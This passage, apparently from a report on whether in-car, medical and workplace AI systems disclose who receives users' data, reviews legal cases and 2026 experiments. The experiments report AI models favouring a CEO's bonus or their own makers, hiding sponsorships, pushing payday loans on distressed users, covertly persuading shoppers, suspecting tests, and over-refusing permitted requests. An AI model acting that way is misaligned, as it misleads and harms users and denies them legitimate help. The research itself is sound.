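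In January 2025 Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, over data collected from phones. Texas alleges that Arity paid app makers, including those behind the family-location app Life360 and the fuel-price app GasBuddy, to include its tracking software. The software allegedly recorded the movements of more than 45 million people, and Arity sold what it inferred about their driving to insurers, including Allstate. Texas says Allstate also bought data from carmakers. Allstate responded that Arity obtains people's consent in a simple and transparent way and complies with the law.

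If Texas is right, the FTC's phone-app route protects drivers only when the app is openly for insurance. Someone who installs an app to find cheap gas has no reason to expect it to send their data to an insurer.

Texas alleges that the phone software could not reliably distinguish drivers from passengers, so a person who rode in a speeding taxi might appear to be a reckless driver. The woman's son can damage her record by driving her car, and this system could also count her driving against him when he is her passenger.

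An assistant built into the car would have no information about the driver's phone. "This car doesn't send your driving data to an insurer" could be true while an app on her phone was sending such data to one. The assistant should limit its answer to the car and mention that phone apps can report too.

### Sleep apnea machines

Medical devices sent data to insurers well before the GM case became public. Many people with sleep apnea, who repeatedly stop breathing at night, sleep with a CPAP machine, which keeps the airway open by blowing air through a mask. In 2018 Marshall Allen of ProPublica reported that Tony Schmidt, a Texan, had discovered that his machine was recording when he used it. The data went to his doctor, the manufacturer, the machine's supplier, and his health insurer.

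Insurers want the data because many patients stop using the machine, and some insurers won't keep paying for an unused one. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, set a widely copied test. To keep coverage after a trial period, a patient had to use the machine for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights in a 30-day stretch during the first three months. A patient who used it for three and a half hours every night would fail.

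This report is easier to defend than GM's. The insurer is paying for the machine and is checking whether the patient uses it, while GM said it was collecting data to coach drivers and then sold the data for use in pricing. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, generally lets medical providers and suppliers send insurers the information needed for payment without asking the patient's permission. Providers and suppliers must give patients a notice of their privacy practices, but a general notice may not make clear that the machine records how many hours it is used.

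Telling the patient also does the insurer very little harm. If she knows about the four-hour test, she may put the mask back on after waking at 2 am, as her doctor and insurer both want. Otherwise she may lose coverage over a rule she could have met. It would be worse if the machine's assistant refused to send the data, because she could then lose coverage even if she had worn the mask all night.

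The law on these reports has changed more than the reports themselves. In 2024 the FTC extended its breach-notification rule to more health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover, so that sharing health data without the user's authorization can count as a breach. A Washington State law that took effect the same year requires consent for sharing many kinds of health data, but it exempts information that HIPAA already protects, which would include most usage reports that suppliers send to insurers for payment. European patients gained broader rights over data from connected medical devices in September 2025, when the EU Data Act began to apply.

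### What the law requires

Drivers received the letters under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law. It lets a consumer reporting agency give an insurer a report on someone, without that person's consent, to use in deciding whether to cover them and at what price. If the insurer then denies or cancels coverage or charges more because of the report, it must notify the customer and name the agency. The customer can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that a new customer's first premium can also require notice if it is higher than it would have been without the report.

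The act thus requires someone to tell the driver, but only after the report has cost her something, so a driver whose premium stays the same gets no letter. The act also covers much less when no agency is involved, because a company that passes on only information about its own dealings with a customer is generally not making a consumer report. A vendor that sent braking records straight to an insurer might therefore fall outside the act. The woman in the leased car could then pay more without getting a letter, which makes the assistant's answer more important to her.

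Under the purpose limitation rule in California's privacy act, a company may use personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the original context. The state's regulations give the example of a cloud storage company that uses people's files to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, which is probably not a compatible purpose. California argues that rating drivers for insurers is similarly unrelated to calling an ambulance or coaching a driver, so GM would probably have broken the rule even if it had disclosed the sales.

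A related rule, data minimization, limits a company's handling of personal data to what is reasonably necessary for a permitted purpose. California alleges that GM broke this rule by keeping driving data for years after OnStar needed it, and by selling records that no insurer in the state could lawfully use. The case was the first to enforce this part of the act. Both rules would also apply to what a driver tells the assistant.

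California argues that the Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides state law here only on accuracy and dispute handling, so states can still forbid secret sales. This answers a defense GM might have raised, that federal law already regulates what companies supply to reporting agencies.

The EU Data Act gives the user more say over where the data go. It covers connected products such as cars and expressly includes virtual assistants that interact with them. Before a customer signs a lease, the lessor must tell her what data the car generates and how she can access them. Before she signs up for a connected service, the provider must also tell her whether it intends to let third parties use the data. She can then have the car's data sent to a company of her choice, including an insurer. That company may use the data only for the purposes she has agreed to and generally may not pass them on without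 her agreement.

Under the act, the driver decides whether an insurer gets her data, much as the FTC imagined for American drivers with phone apps. Her son benefits less, because the act gives these rights to whoever owns or leases the car, not to someone who borrows it for an afternoon. When the data are about him, his mother needs a separate legal basis under EU data protection law to have them sent to an insurer.

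None of these laws specifically requires an assistant to answer when a driver asks who receives her data. But they make a false answer riskier for the vendor, because it would contradict the disclosures the law requires elsewhere.

### What case reports can and cannot show

These cases show that the problem arises in practice. If California's account is correct, a large carmaker put a false "no" in its own privacy notice, and a vendor could plausibly write one into a system prompt. The 370,000 wrong answers also show a kind of error that an argument about honesty alone would not cover.

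These cases are poor evidence of how common secret reporting is. The GM case became public because journalists found it, and nobody has a reason to sue a carmaker that explains its program properly. Settlements also leave facts unresolved, which is why official accounts can still differ by a year or more on the date of the first sale to Verisk.

The complaints don't show how many drivers paid more, or how much more they paid. Some careful drivers may have paid less because of the reports, but they would have received no letter and had nothing to complain about. The FTC quotes customers who say they would have declined Smart Driver if they had known about the sales, and there is no reason to doubt them. But people who complain to GM are not typical of its customers, so we can't infer from their complaints how many of the 10 million would have joined anyway for a discount.

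The misleading answers in these cases came from screens, notices and company staff, not from a language model. A vendor completely controls the wording of those sources. A model composes its own replies, so it might disclose a report that the vendor wanted hidden or deny one that the vendor was willing to admit.

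## Cases in which workplace systems reported to employers

An employer that monitors its staff has a better claim to the records than the insurers in the GM case had. It often owns the laptop, scanner or van, and it chose and pays for the assistant. It also has duties that can require records, such as keeping the workplace safe and investigating harassment complaints, and it may have to pay when one of its drivers causes a crash.

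Employees have less freedom to refuse monitoring than drivers, who can usually find an insurance policy that isn't usage-based. An employee who objects to the office assistant's logs may have to find another job, and she can lose her current one because of what they record. Even if the employer is the rightful principal, it may still have to tell its staff what it records, a duty that European courts and regulators have examined in detail.

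### A sales engineer's private messages

The European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is a leading judgment on employers who read their employees' messages. A private company in Bucharest asked Bogdan Bărbulescu, one of its sales engineers, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions, though he already had a personal one. The company rules he had signed banned personal use of office computers but did not mention message monitoring.

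On July 3, 2007, the Bucharest office circulated a notice about a colleague dismissed partly for private use of the internet. In it the company warned staff, "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed the notice between July 3 and July 13. The company recorded his messages in real time from July 5 to July 13, so he may have signed after the recording began.

At 4:30 pm on July 13, the company told him that it had monitored his messages, but not whether it had read them. It also showed him charts comparing his internet use with his colleagues'. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his personal account. The company dismissed him on August 1.

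The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. The first court reasoned that once the employee had denied any private use, the company could check only by reading his messages. This is the company's best argument, since a chart of internet traffic cannot show whether someone is chatting with a customer or a fiancée. But the company had already been recording the contents of his messages for eight days when it first asked him about them.

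In January 2016 a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, that Romania had not violated Bărbulescu's rights. In September 2017 the Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, found by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. The judges awarded Bărbulescu no damages because they considered the finding itself sufficient.

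The defendant was Romania, because the Convention binds states and not private companies. The judges therefore asked whether the Romanian courts had properly weighed the employee's privacy against the company's interests. They gave countries wide latitude in regulating monitoring, but listed six factors that national courts should consider.

| Factor | What the Romanian courts missed | What it would mean for the employee's draft complaint |
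|---|---|---|
| Notice | whether he knew in advance that the company might read his messages | a clear warning before she starts typing |
| Extent | the company had recorded everything he wrote | one chat or a year of them; the text or only the times |
| Reason | they cited risks he had never posed | a suspected leak, for example, and not curiosity about her complaint |
| Less intrusive means | whether the company could have avoided reading the messages | a narrow search by someone other than her manager |
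| Consequences | he had received the most severe penalty, dismissal | whether the chat could cost her the job |
| Safeguards | when the company first read the messages | nobody reads the text unless she has had that warning |

### The employee's question under the European test

In Bărbulescu v. Romania, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished monitoring the flow of employees' communications from monitoring their content, and required a weightier reason for monitoring content. That distinction applies to an employee who asks "Can my manager read this chat?" in any of the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. Microsoft separates its records in much the same way, with an audit log of Copilot use and copies of the chats in the employee's mailbox. An employer checking whether staff use Copilot would need only the log.

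A rule against private use does not count as a warning about monitoring. Romanian prosecutors had decided that the ban made the monitoring foreseeable, but the Grand Chamber treated the ban and the warning as separate. It added that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". An employee who is told only that the assistant is for work has therefore not been warned that other people can read her chats. She may not even be breaking the rule if she uses it to complain about her manager, since that is arguably work.

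A handbook line such as "the company may monitor its systems" comes closer to adequate notice, but it is probably too vague if the company intends to read what people type. Employers should normally explain clearly what kind of monitoring they do.

The employer has its own reason to want a truthful assistant. If Copilot tells an employee that authorized staff can read the chat, she has been clearly warned about whatever she types next. But if it tells her the chat is private, a court would have good reason to doubt that she was properly warned, even if the handbook mentioned monitoring.

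Under the test, an employer may read the chat even if she objects, provided it has warned her, has a good reason and searches narrowly. It may sometimes act without warning. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden cameras at a supermarket whose manager suspected staff of large-scale theft. An assistant should not alert an employee to that kind of investigation, but a general answer about who can read chats would not do so.

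### Amazon's warehouse scanners in France

Monitoring can be unlawful even when workers are told about it. In Amazon's French warehouses, each worker carries a handheld scanner, and every scan adds to a record of that person's work quality, productivity and inactivity. On December 27, 2023, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the subsidiary that runs the warehouses €32 million over its monitoring of workers (*Employee monitoring*, 2024).

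CNIL ruled three of the measurements illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The first flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last, on the theory that people who hurry make mistakes. The second flagged a scanner that had been idle for ten minutes or more. The third recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. CNIL objected that workers might have to justify any pause.

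Amazon appealed, and on December 23, 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, the court found that the measurements went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that, in the court's view, the speed flag helps find misplaced stock and does not make anyone work faster, the ten-minute flag ignores shorter pauses, and the third measurement covers only the minutes around scheduled breaks.

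Amazon lost on the issue of data storage because it had kept every indicator for every worker for 31 days without showing why it needed them for that long. CNIL had suggested that weekly totals would be enough for assessing and training workers.

Amazon also did not contest that it had failed to inform people, although it defended timing its workers' pauses in court. Until April 2020, it had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting data about them. It had not properly informed employees and visitors about video surveillance either.

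The appeal also shows a risk of assistants that refuse to keep records. If an assistant in the scanners had stopped logging idle time in January 2024 because the regulator had called the logging illegal, it would have spent nearly two years withholding records that the highest court then found lawful to collect. An assistant that simply answered a worker's question about the ten-minute flag would have been right both before and after the ruling.

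### Cameras in Amazon's delivery vans

In the United States, Amazon began installing AI cameras in delivery vans in 2021. Many of the drivers work for contractors that deliver for Amazon, so both the contractor and Amazon may want the records. According to GeekWire, the system, Netradyne's Driveri, has four cameras that face the road, the driver and the sides of the van. The software analyzes the footage as the van moves and warns the driver aloud, for instance when it detects distraction.

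Amazon told drivers about this monitoring. The consent form quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon mandating drivers sign 'biometric consent' form or lose jobs* lists location, speed, acceleration, braking, turns and following distance, and says that Amazon may create biometric information from a driver's photograph. Amazon's *Ground transportation privacy policy* says that Amazon or its partners may install cameras in drivers' vehicles. Its notice about the cameras, titled *Privacy policy*, says that the driver's company may receive personal information through a secure portal and use it for safety programs, incident investigations and "employment purposes". Designated Amazon staff may also see this information.

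The van could use that notice alone to give a good answer to a driver who asked, "Does anyone else see how I drive?", but the notice gives her no way to decline. EFF, a digital rights group, says drivers had to consent "as a condition of delivering Amazon packages" and calls this coercion. One contractor told the news site Motherboard about a driver who refused to sign.

EFF points to Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's face scan and lets people sue over violations. The law counts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment as valid consent, which limits workers' choice. Employers elsewhere in the country have even more freedom. A privacy lawyer told S&P Global in 2021 that state law generally lets employers monitor workers, particularly with notice, as long as they stay out of private spaces such as bathrooms.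 When notice is most of the protection a worker has, an assistant that gives a wrong answer about monitoring takes away much of that protection.

Drivers also need to know about individual reports, because the cameras make mistakes. In Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023), a driver recalls that a colleague received a violation for being on the phone when he had only scratched his beard. He was able to dispute the violation because he had heard about it. She also says she has to pull over to drink her coffee, since the system treats a sip at the wheel as distraction. Amazon told Fortune that the cameras are there for safety and that collisions had fallen by 35% since it began using them. The cameras may well prevent crashes even though they make some mistakes about what drivers are doing.

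### Assistants that talk to truck drivers

Trucking companies now have dashcams that talk with drivers. Coker Jones's *Samsara introduces new AI capabilities* describes a 2026 demonstration by Samsara, which sells cameras and tracking software to fleets. When Samsara's head of safety climbed into a truck, an AI agent greeted him through the dashcam on a recorded line. It asked him to turn off the radio, gave him his safety score, mentioned that he had followed another vehicle too closely that week, and suggested leaving four seconds of space. When he asked about hazards on his route, it told him about a construction zone ten minutes ahead.

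This is an embedded assistant in the full sense, and the vendor's customer is the driver's employer. Samsara also sells AI ride-alongs, which assess 10 to 30 minutes of driving against 22 factors that the company considers the best predictors of crashes. The manager can watch the video and read an AI-written summary. Samsara's chief product officer, Johan Land, said fleets can choose whether to tell the driver about the ride-along.

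Samsara offers it because drivers tend to be on their best behavior when someone sits next to them, a point made both by Land and in Samsara's announcement. A manager who rides along therefore learns little about how someone normally drives. The announcement adds that 45% of the drivers Samsara polled had never had a ride-along.

But that reason only supports keeping the timing secret. A fleet could tell all drivers when it hires them that the software may assess any half hour of any trip and send the manager the video. Few people can stay on their best behavior for a whole year, and a fleet would have little reason to object if its drivers did. If a driver then asked the assistant, "Are you assessing me right now?", it could give the same reply on every trip, that the company uses unannounced ride-alongs and that it can't say when they happen.

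Systems also differ in whether the driver or the manager hears about a mistake first. In Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*, the president of Dohrn Transfer, an Illinois carrier that uses Samsara's cameras, says of his drivers, "They get so many nudges before it lets the company know." This seems fair, because a driver who puts the phone down right away may never appear in a report.

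Not all drivers can count on a warning before an event is reported to their manager. Samsara explains on its help pages that an event uploads to the manager's inbox when the camera detects it, and that the fleet can configure optional spoken alerts to the driver. Motive, a competitor, gives each event a confidence score. Its system sends high-confidence events straight to the manager's dashboard, and Motive's own staff review the doubtful ones, so people outside the driver's company may also see her video. An assistant's promise to warn the driver first could therefore be true in some trucks and false in others.

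Some of the vendors' language would mislead drivers if an assistant repeated it. Geotab describes its camera system as a private, onboard co-pilot, but the system also flags serious events for managers. Motive's *Use Driver Privacy Mode (AI On) on the Fleet Dashboard* describes a setting that turns off video and audio recording of the driver while the AI continues to generate safety events. If an assistant then told drivers "The camera isn't recording you", the statement would be true, but most drivers would wrongly conclude that nothing they did could reach the manager. The setting is still a real improvement, and it is the kind of less intrusive method that the European judges wanted the Romanian courts to consider.

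The records can also reach insurers. Transport Topics describes an insurance product, developed by the broker Marsh with Samsara and the insurer Inigo, that can use driving data in underwriting and pricing. Motive's assistant, Atlas, drafts messages to drivers and summarizes safety data for managers, and a voice version now talks to drivers in the cab. According to FreightWaves' *Motive unveils integrated AI Stack at Vision 26*, managers can also pull Motive's data into ChatGPT or Claude, for example to write a report for renegotiating their insurance. Telling a truck driver "only your manager sees this" could therefore also be wrong.

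Fleets need not give up the cameras because of these cases. Dohrn had 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though two quarters at one carrier are weak evidence because weather and traffic also vary. A risk specialist at Marsh told Transport Topics that there is clearer evidence that driver alerts reduce collisions than that coaching prevents rare catastrophic crashes. Alerts work without a report to anyone, so a fleet can't justify secret reports by pointing to accidents that the alerts prevented. Reports do have other uses, such as identifying drivers who ignore the alerts.

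### What an office administrator can search and export

An office assistant's history can include a worker's first draft, a question she was embarrassed to ask a colleague, or a complaint she decided not to make, whereas a camera records what a driver does on the road. The worker's prompts remain in the history even if she closes the document without saving it.

Microsoft's tools for searching and exporting Copilot chats, described earlier, have counterparts at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI offers companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise a compliance interface for exporting their employees' conversations, so an employee who moved her draft from Copilot to the company's ChatGPT account would gain little privacy. Google's Vault, a tool for legal and internal investigations, can search and export Gemini chats from work accounts.

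Switching to a personal account might not keep an employee's messages from her employer if she uses the office computer. Bărbulescu's employer obtained five messages from his personal account. An office AI assistant usually can't see what other software the employer has installed on the computer, so it should say that its answers cover only its own records.

An employer takes a risk by looking at an employee's draft complaint. In an American retaliation case, the employee generally has to show that whoever punished her knew about her complaint. Microsoft's audit system also records administrators' searches, so if her manager had someone export the draft and then demoted her, the log could help prove what the manager knew and when. An honest employer would therefore do well to keep complaints from the people they are about, and to let the assistant tell employees that this has been done.

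### What the notice laws require

The GDPR requires an employer to inform workers when it collects their data, whether or not they ask. Under Articles 12 and 13, the employer must explain in plain language why it collects the data, the legal basis, how long it will keep the data, and any recipients or categories of recipients. Breaches can lead to large fines, and Amazon has received one. The law also makes it hard for an employer to rely on consent, because workers who fear for their jobs can't freely refuse.

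A worker can also request a copy of her data, but the request may not reveal who has read it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man could learn when and why employees of a Finnish bank had looked at his records, but not normally who those employees were, because staff acting on the bank's instructions do not count as recipients of the data. By the same reasoning, the worker has a firm right to know that the company keeps her chats and what it uses them for, but a much weaker right to know whether her manager has read them.

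New York's law requires less. Since May 2022, private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use have had to give new employees written notice, obtain their acknowledgment, and post the notice where staff can see it. The notice must state that the employer may monitor such use "at any and all times and by any lawful means". The state attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

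An employer can meet that requirement with a single sentence that doesn't mention an AI assistant, how long it keeps chats, or who can read them. The employee may have signed it among a dozen other forms on her first day, years before the company bought the assistant. Even if her employer has given her everything the law requires, she may still have good reason to ask whether her manager can read the chat.

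Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns trucking companies that differences among US states' wiretap, biometric and notice laws create major legal risk. A carrier whose trucks cross several states could avoid some of that risk by giving all its drivers the fullest notice that any of those states requires.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system at work. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. Software that scores truck drivers on 22 factors would very probably qualify. An office assistant that only helps people write probably would not, even if the employer can search its records, because the classification depends on the system's intended use. That might change if the employer used a second AI to evaluate workers based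 on their chats.

This duty was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that July, postponed it to December 2, 2027. A European fleet that introduces AI ride-alongs before then must still inform its drivers under the GDPR, which applies whether a person or a program does the scoring.

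## Experiments on whom language models favour

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to weigh a vendor's instructions against a user's interests. Experiments from 2026 show how models from several companies behave when two parties' interests conflict.

### Advice to a boss with a bonus at stake

So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whether a model's advice depends on whom it reports to. Eight models advised a fictional company on how much to spend on a project. The researchers told each model that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million, and instructed it to be objective and to consider long-term value as well as short-term results.

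The researchers varied three things across 5,757 trials:

- Two sentences in the system prompt made the model accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm.
- Projected income was either $9.84 million, enough for the bonus, or $9.77 million, just short of it.
- The project was a research program, a marketing campaign or an equipment purchase. Cutting either of the first two would raise operating income by at least $75,000 and secure the bonus. Cutting the equipment would not change operating income, so it served as a control.

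The researchers scored each answer by the share of the project's budget that the model proposed cutting, and compared trials in which the bonus was at stake with trials in which it was safe.

| The model reported to | Extra share of the budget cut when the bonus was at stake |
|---|---|
| the chief executive | 8.1 points |
| the board | 3.5 points |
| the audit firm | 4.3 points |

On a $75,000 budget, 8.1 points is about $6,100. Some of that may be sensible, since an adviser with no loyalty to anyone might also save money when a company is about to miss a target. The effect of reporting to the chief executive is therefore the gap between the first and last rows, 3.8 points, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). The gap between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined is 4.2 points, which is significant (p = 0.027). The equipment purchase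 showed no effect under any of the three arrangements.

A follow-up gives better evidence of loyalty. All the models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The models cut an extra 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and an extra 4.2 when it went to the other executive.

Another follow-up is less convincing than it looks. The researchers told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting the research program, and the gap between the chief executive and the auditor grew to 7.8 points. But they had left out DeepSeek R1 because its result went strongly the other way, and including it reduces the gap to 4.2 points. Most of the 7.8 points also came from models that reported to the auditor and advised smaller cuts when the bonus was at stake. Models that reported to the chief executive barely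 changed their advice, so the result looks more like caution toward the auditor than loyalty to the chief executive.

The models also differed a lot. Five of them cut between 9.5 and 18.8 points more for the chief executive's bonus, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such effect. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests, to include models likely to respond and models likely to resist, so the average is weak evidence about models in general. All eight are old by late-2026 standards.

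Adding one sentence to the prompt that described the bonus as a conflict of interest that must not influence the advice reduced the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models tested. Asking the model to identify any conflicts before answering helped less, and asking it to consider all stakeholders hardly helped.

These models had no user to inform and no records to pass on, so the experiment is only loosely related to the driver's question. It is more relevant to the employee's complaint. If an office assistant's prompt makes it accountable to her manager, its advice on whether to file the complaint might slightly favour the manager even if nobody asked for that. But the experiment doesn't show whether the assistant would tell her that the manager can read the chat.

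### How models discuss their makers' scandals

A model might also favor the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used 25 differently worded requests to have 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, giving higher grades to answers that were kinder to the company.

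Comparing average grades would be misleading, because some scandals are worse than others and some models are kinder to everyone. The researchers therefore fitted a model that separates these influences:

favorability = overall average + model + story + request + grader + partiality × m

Here m is +½ when the story is about the company that made the model and −½ when it is about another company. Partiality is then how much more leniently a company's models judge that company than others. A value of 1 would mean that they always excused their maker and always condemned other companies.

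The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. The models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable partiality. Claude Opus 4.7 gave one of the more extreme answers. After reading about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, it advised the user not to change anything significant about the relationship with Anthropic.

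For all four companies whose models showed a detectable bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognizing a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 voiced some suspicion of being tested in at least 23 answers. The results also don't show whether a company trained its models to protect its reputation, caused the bias by accident, or had a model that developed the bias independently.

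The driver is asking about a carmaker and an insurer, but all the stories were about AI companies, so Google's good result doesn't show that Gemini would be frank about GM, and xAI's poor one doesn't show that Grok would cover for Tesla. A slight tilt in tone matters less when the question has a yes-or-no answer. But she could never detect such a tilt from her own conversations, because finding it took a statistical test over many answers.

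*The Quiet Bundling*, a Substack post, describes a cruder form of the same preference in coding agents that had to choose an AI company's software kit for a program. Claude picked Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex picked OpenAI's nearly every time. Codex mostly switched when it read that the rival's kit was better, but Claude did not.

### A test set for loyalty

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a project commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, Greenwood (2026) tries to turn legal loyalty into something a program can check. A contract lists the agent's duties, which include acting on requests, staying within its authority and disclosing conflicts. A second file lists what the user has authorized, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers. The model receives both as instructions and responds to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses.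 Seven automatic checks detect particular behaviors, and another model judges whether the whole response did what the scenario required.

The published run, from April 2026, tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It shows how the method works but provides little evidence about current assistants. The model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios.

Only three of the 47 scenarios triggered the check for conflicts of interest, and the model passed all three. In one, it was supposed to recommend a television and disclose any affiliated sellers. It recommended three televisions without an explicit disclosure and still passed, because no commission had influenced its choice. An assistant that gives good advice but hides who pays its vendor could therefore pass such a check.

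In all seven failures, the model refused a request it should have fulfilled. It would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic or recommend a restaurant, apparently because it treated its list of approved sellers as a list of everything it was allowed to discuss. A car assistant given a long list of duties to make it loyal might similarly refuse to discuss the insurer at all, even when its vendor would let it answer.

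In one of the failures, which is close to the subject of reporting, a user asked GPT-4o mini for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank. The model refused on privacy grounds, and the judge marked this as a failure because the model should have prepared the report with care. That grade is debatable, because the request doesn't show that John Doe had agreed to the report. Asking about his consent first would have served everyone better than either refusing outright or complying immediately.

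Another scenario required the model to disclose a commission that the user's request did not mention. Greenwood records that an earlier version of the conflict check had passed the model's answer only because it found no sign of payment. The revised version marks the check as not applicable. A test of car assistants would need the same care, because an assistant that doesn't know about the insurer can't be loyal or disloyal in what it says about the insurer.

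### Sponsored flights and payday loans

Sponsored advice is the best-studied conflict of interest between vendors and users, and it now involves a lot of money. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in August that ChatGPT advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The model could see two flights that suited the user, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

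Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

To find out what drove these choices, the researchers gave the models exact figures for commission and wealth and fitted this equation:

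log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

The term α is the model's starting tendency, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Suppose the fares are $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000. At a 10% commission, the company earns $135 on the more expensive flight from either user. Most models responded to the user's loss and, less consistently, to the commission.

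Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they repeated the work in *Just Ask for a Table*. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model behaved as if it were following the operator's suggestion unless the user plainly couldn't afford the product, rather than pursuing the commission.

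The next experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to silent compliance. The user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The models misled users by leaving out information, and the researchers found no false statements about any flight's price, length or stops.

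Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of sponsored recommendations, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, its responses concealed the sponsorship about 98% of the time. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model which treats users well in one respect, such as its recommendations, will also disclose what they need to know.

The 65% figure depends on how the replies are judged. Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same 1,000 replies. One found a hidden sponsorship in 5% of them, and the other two found one in 33% and 34%. In an earlier attempt, the judge also read the models' private reasoning, saw the word "sponsoring" there and wrongly concluded that the user had been informed. The judges agreed much more closely on simpler matters, such as whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight at all.

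Some of the worst results concerned loans. In trials by Maier and colleagues, a user told an assistant that they were in financial distress. The assistant's instructions promoted payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such a loan in all 200 trials, and ten models with downloadable weights did so in 958 of 1,000. The counts came from a search for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they could include warnings against these loans. A check of 30 replies, a small sample, suggested that such warnings were rare.

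Instructions can reduce the bias, but not reliably. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, which helped in many cases. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, the rate of sponsored recommendations mostly rose, often to above 90%. A carmaker that adds "always put the driver first" to its assistant's system prompt should test the effect.

Users had more success by asking for a neutral table of all the flights before a recommendation. This cut the average rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten models with downloadable weights, and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The woman in the leased car could try something similar by asking for a list of every company that receives data from the car. But her assistant may have no such list to draw on, whereas the flight assistant had both prices.

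In all these trials, the vendor's interest was in the system prompt, which the user could not see. The insurance program might be hidden from a driver in the same way. The users never asked whether anyone was paying for the recommendation, so the results bear on whether an assistant will volunteer information and leave open what it would say to a driver who asks.

### When the vendor wants something hidden

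In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told some models to hide that they were promoting certain books. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, so a person choosing at random would take a promoted book about 20% of the time.

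| What the participant used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Secrecy made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than the search engine, and only 14.6% of its users noticed any steering. The results did not differ significantly among the five models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

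Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, which is a problem for anyone relying on disclosure to protect shoppers. This matters less for the driver, who wants to know a fact and can act on it later, away from the assistant.

The driver would probably find deception harder to notice than the shoppers did. A shopper can see a chatbot praising one book more than the others, but if the car's assistant tells the driver that nobody else gets her data, she has nothing to compare the answer with until her premium changes.

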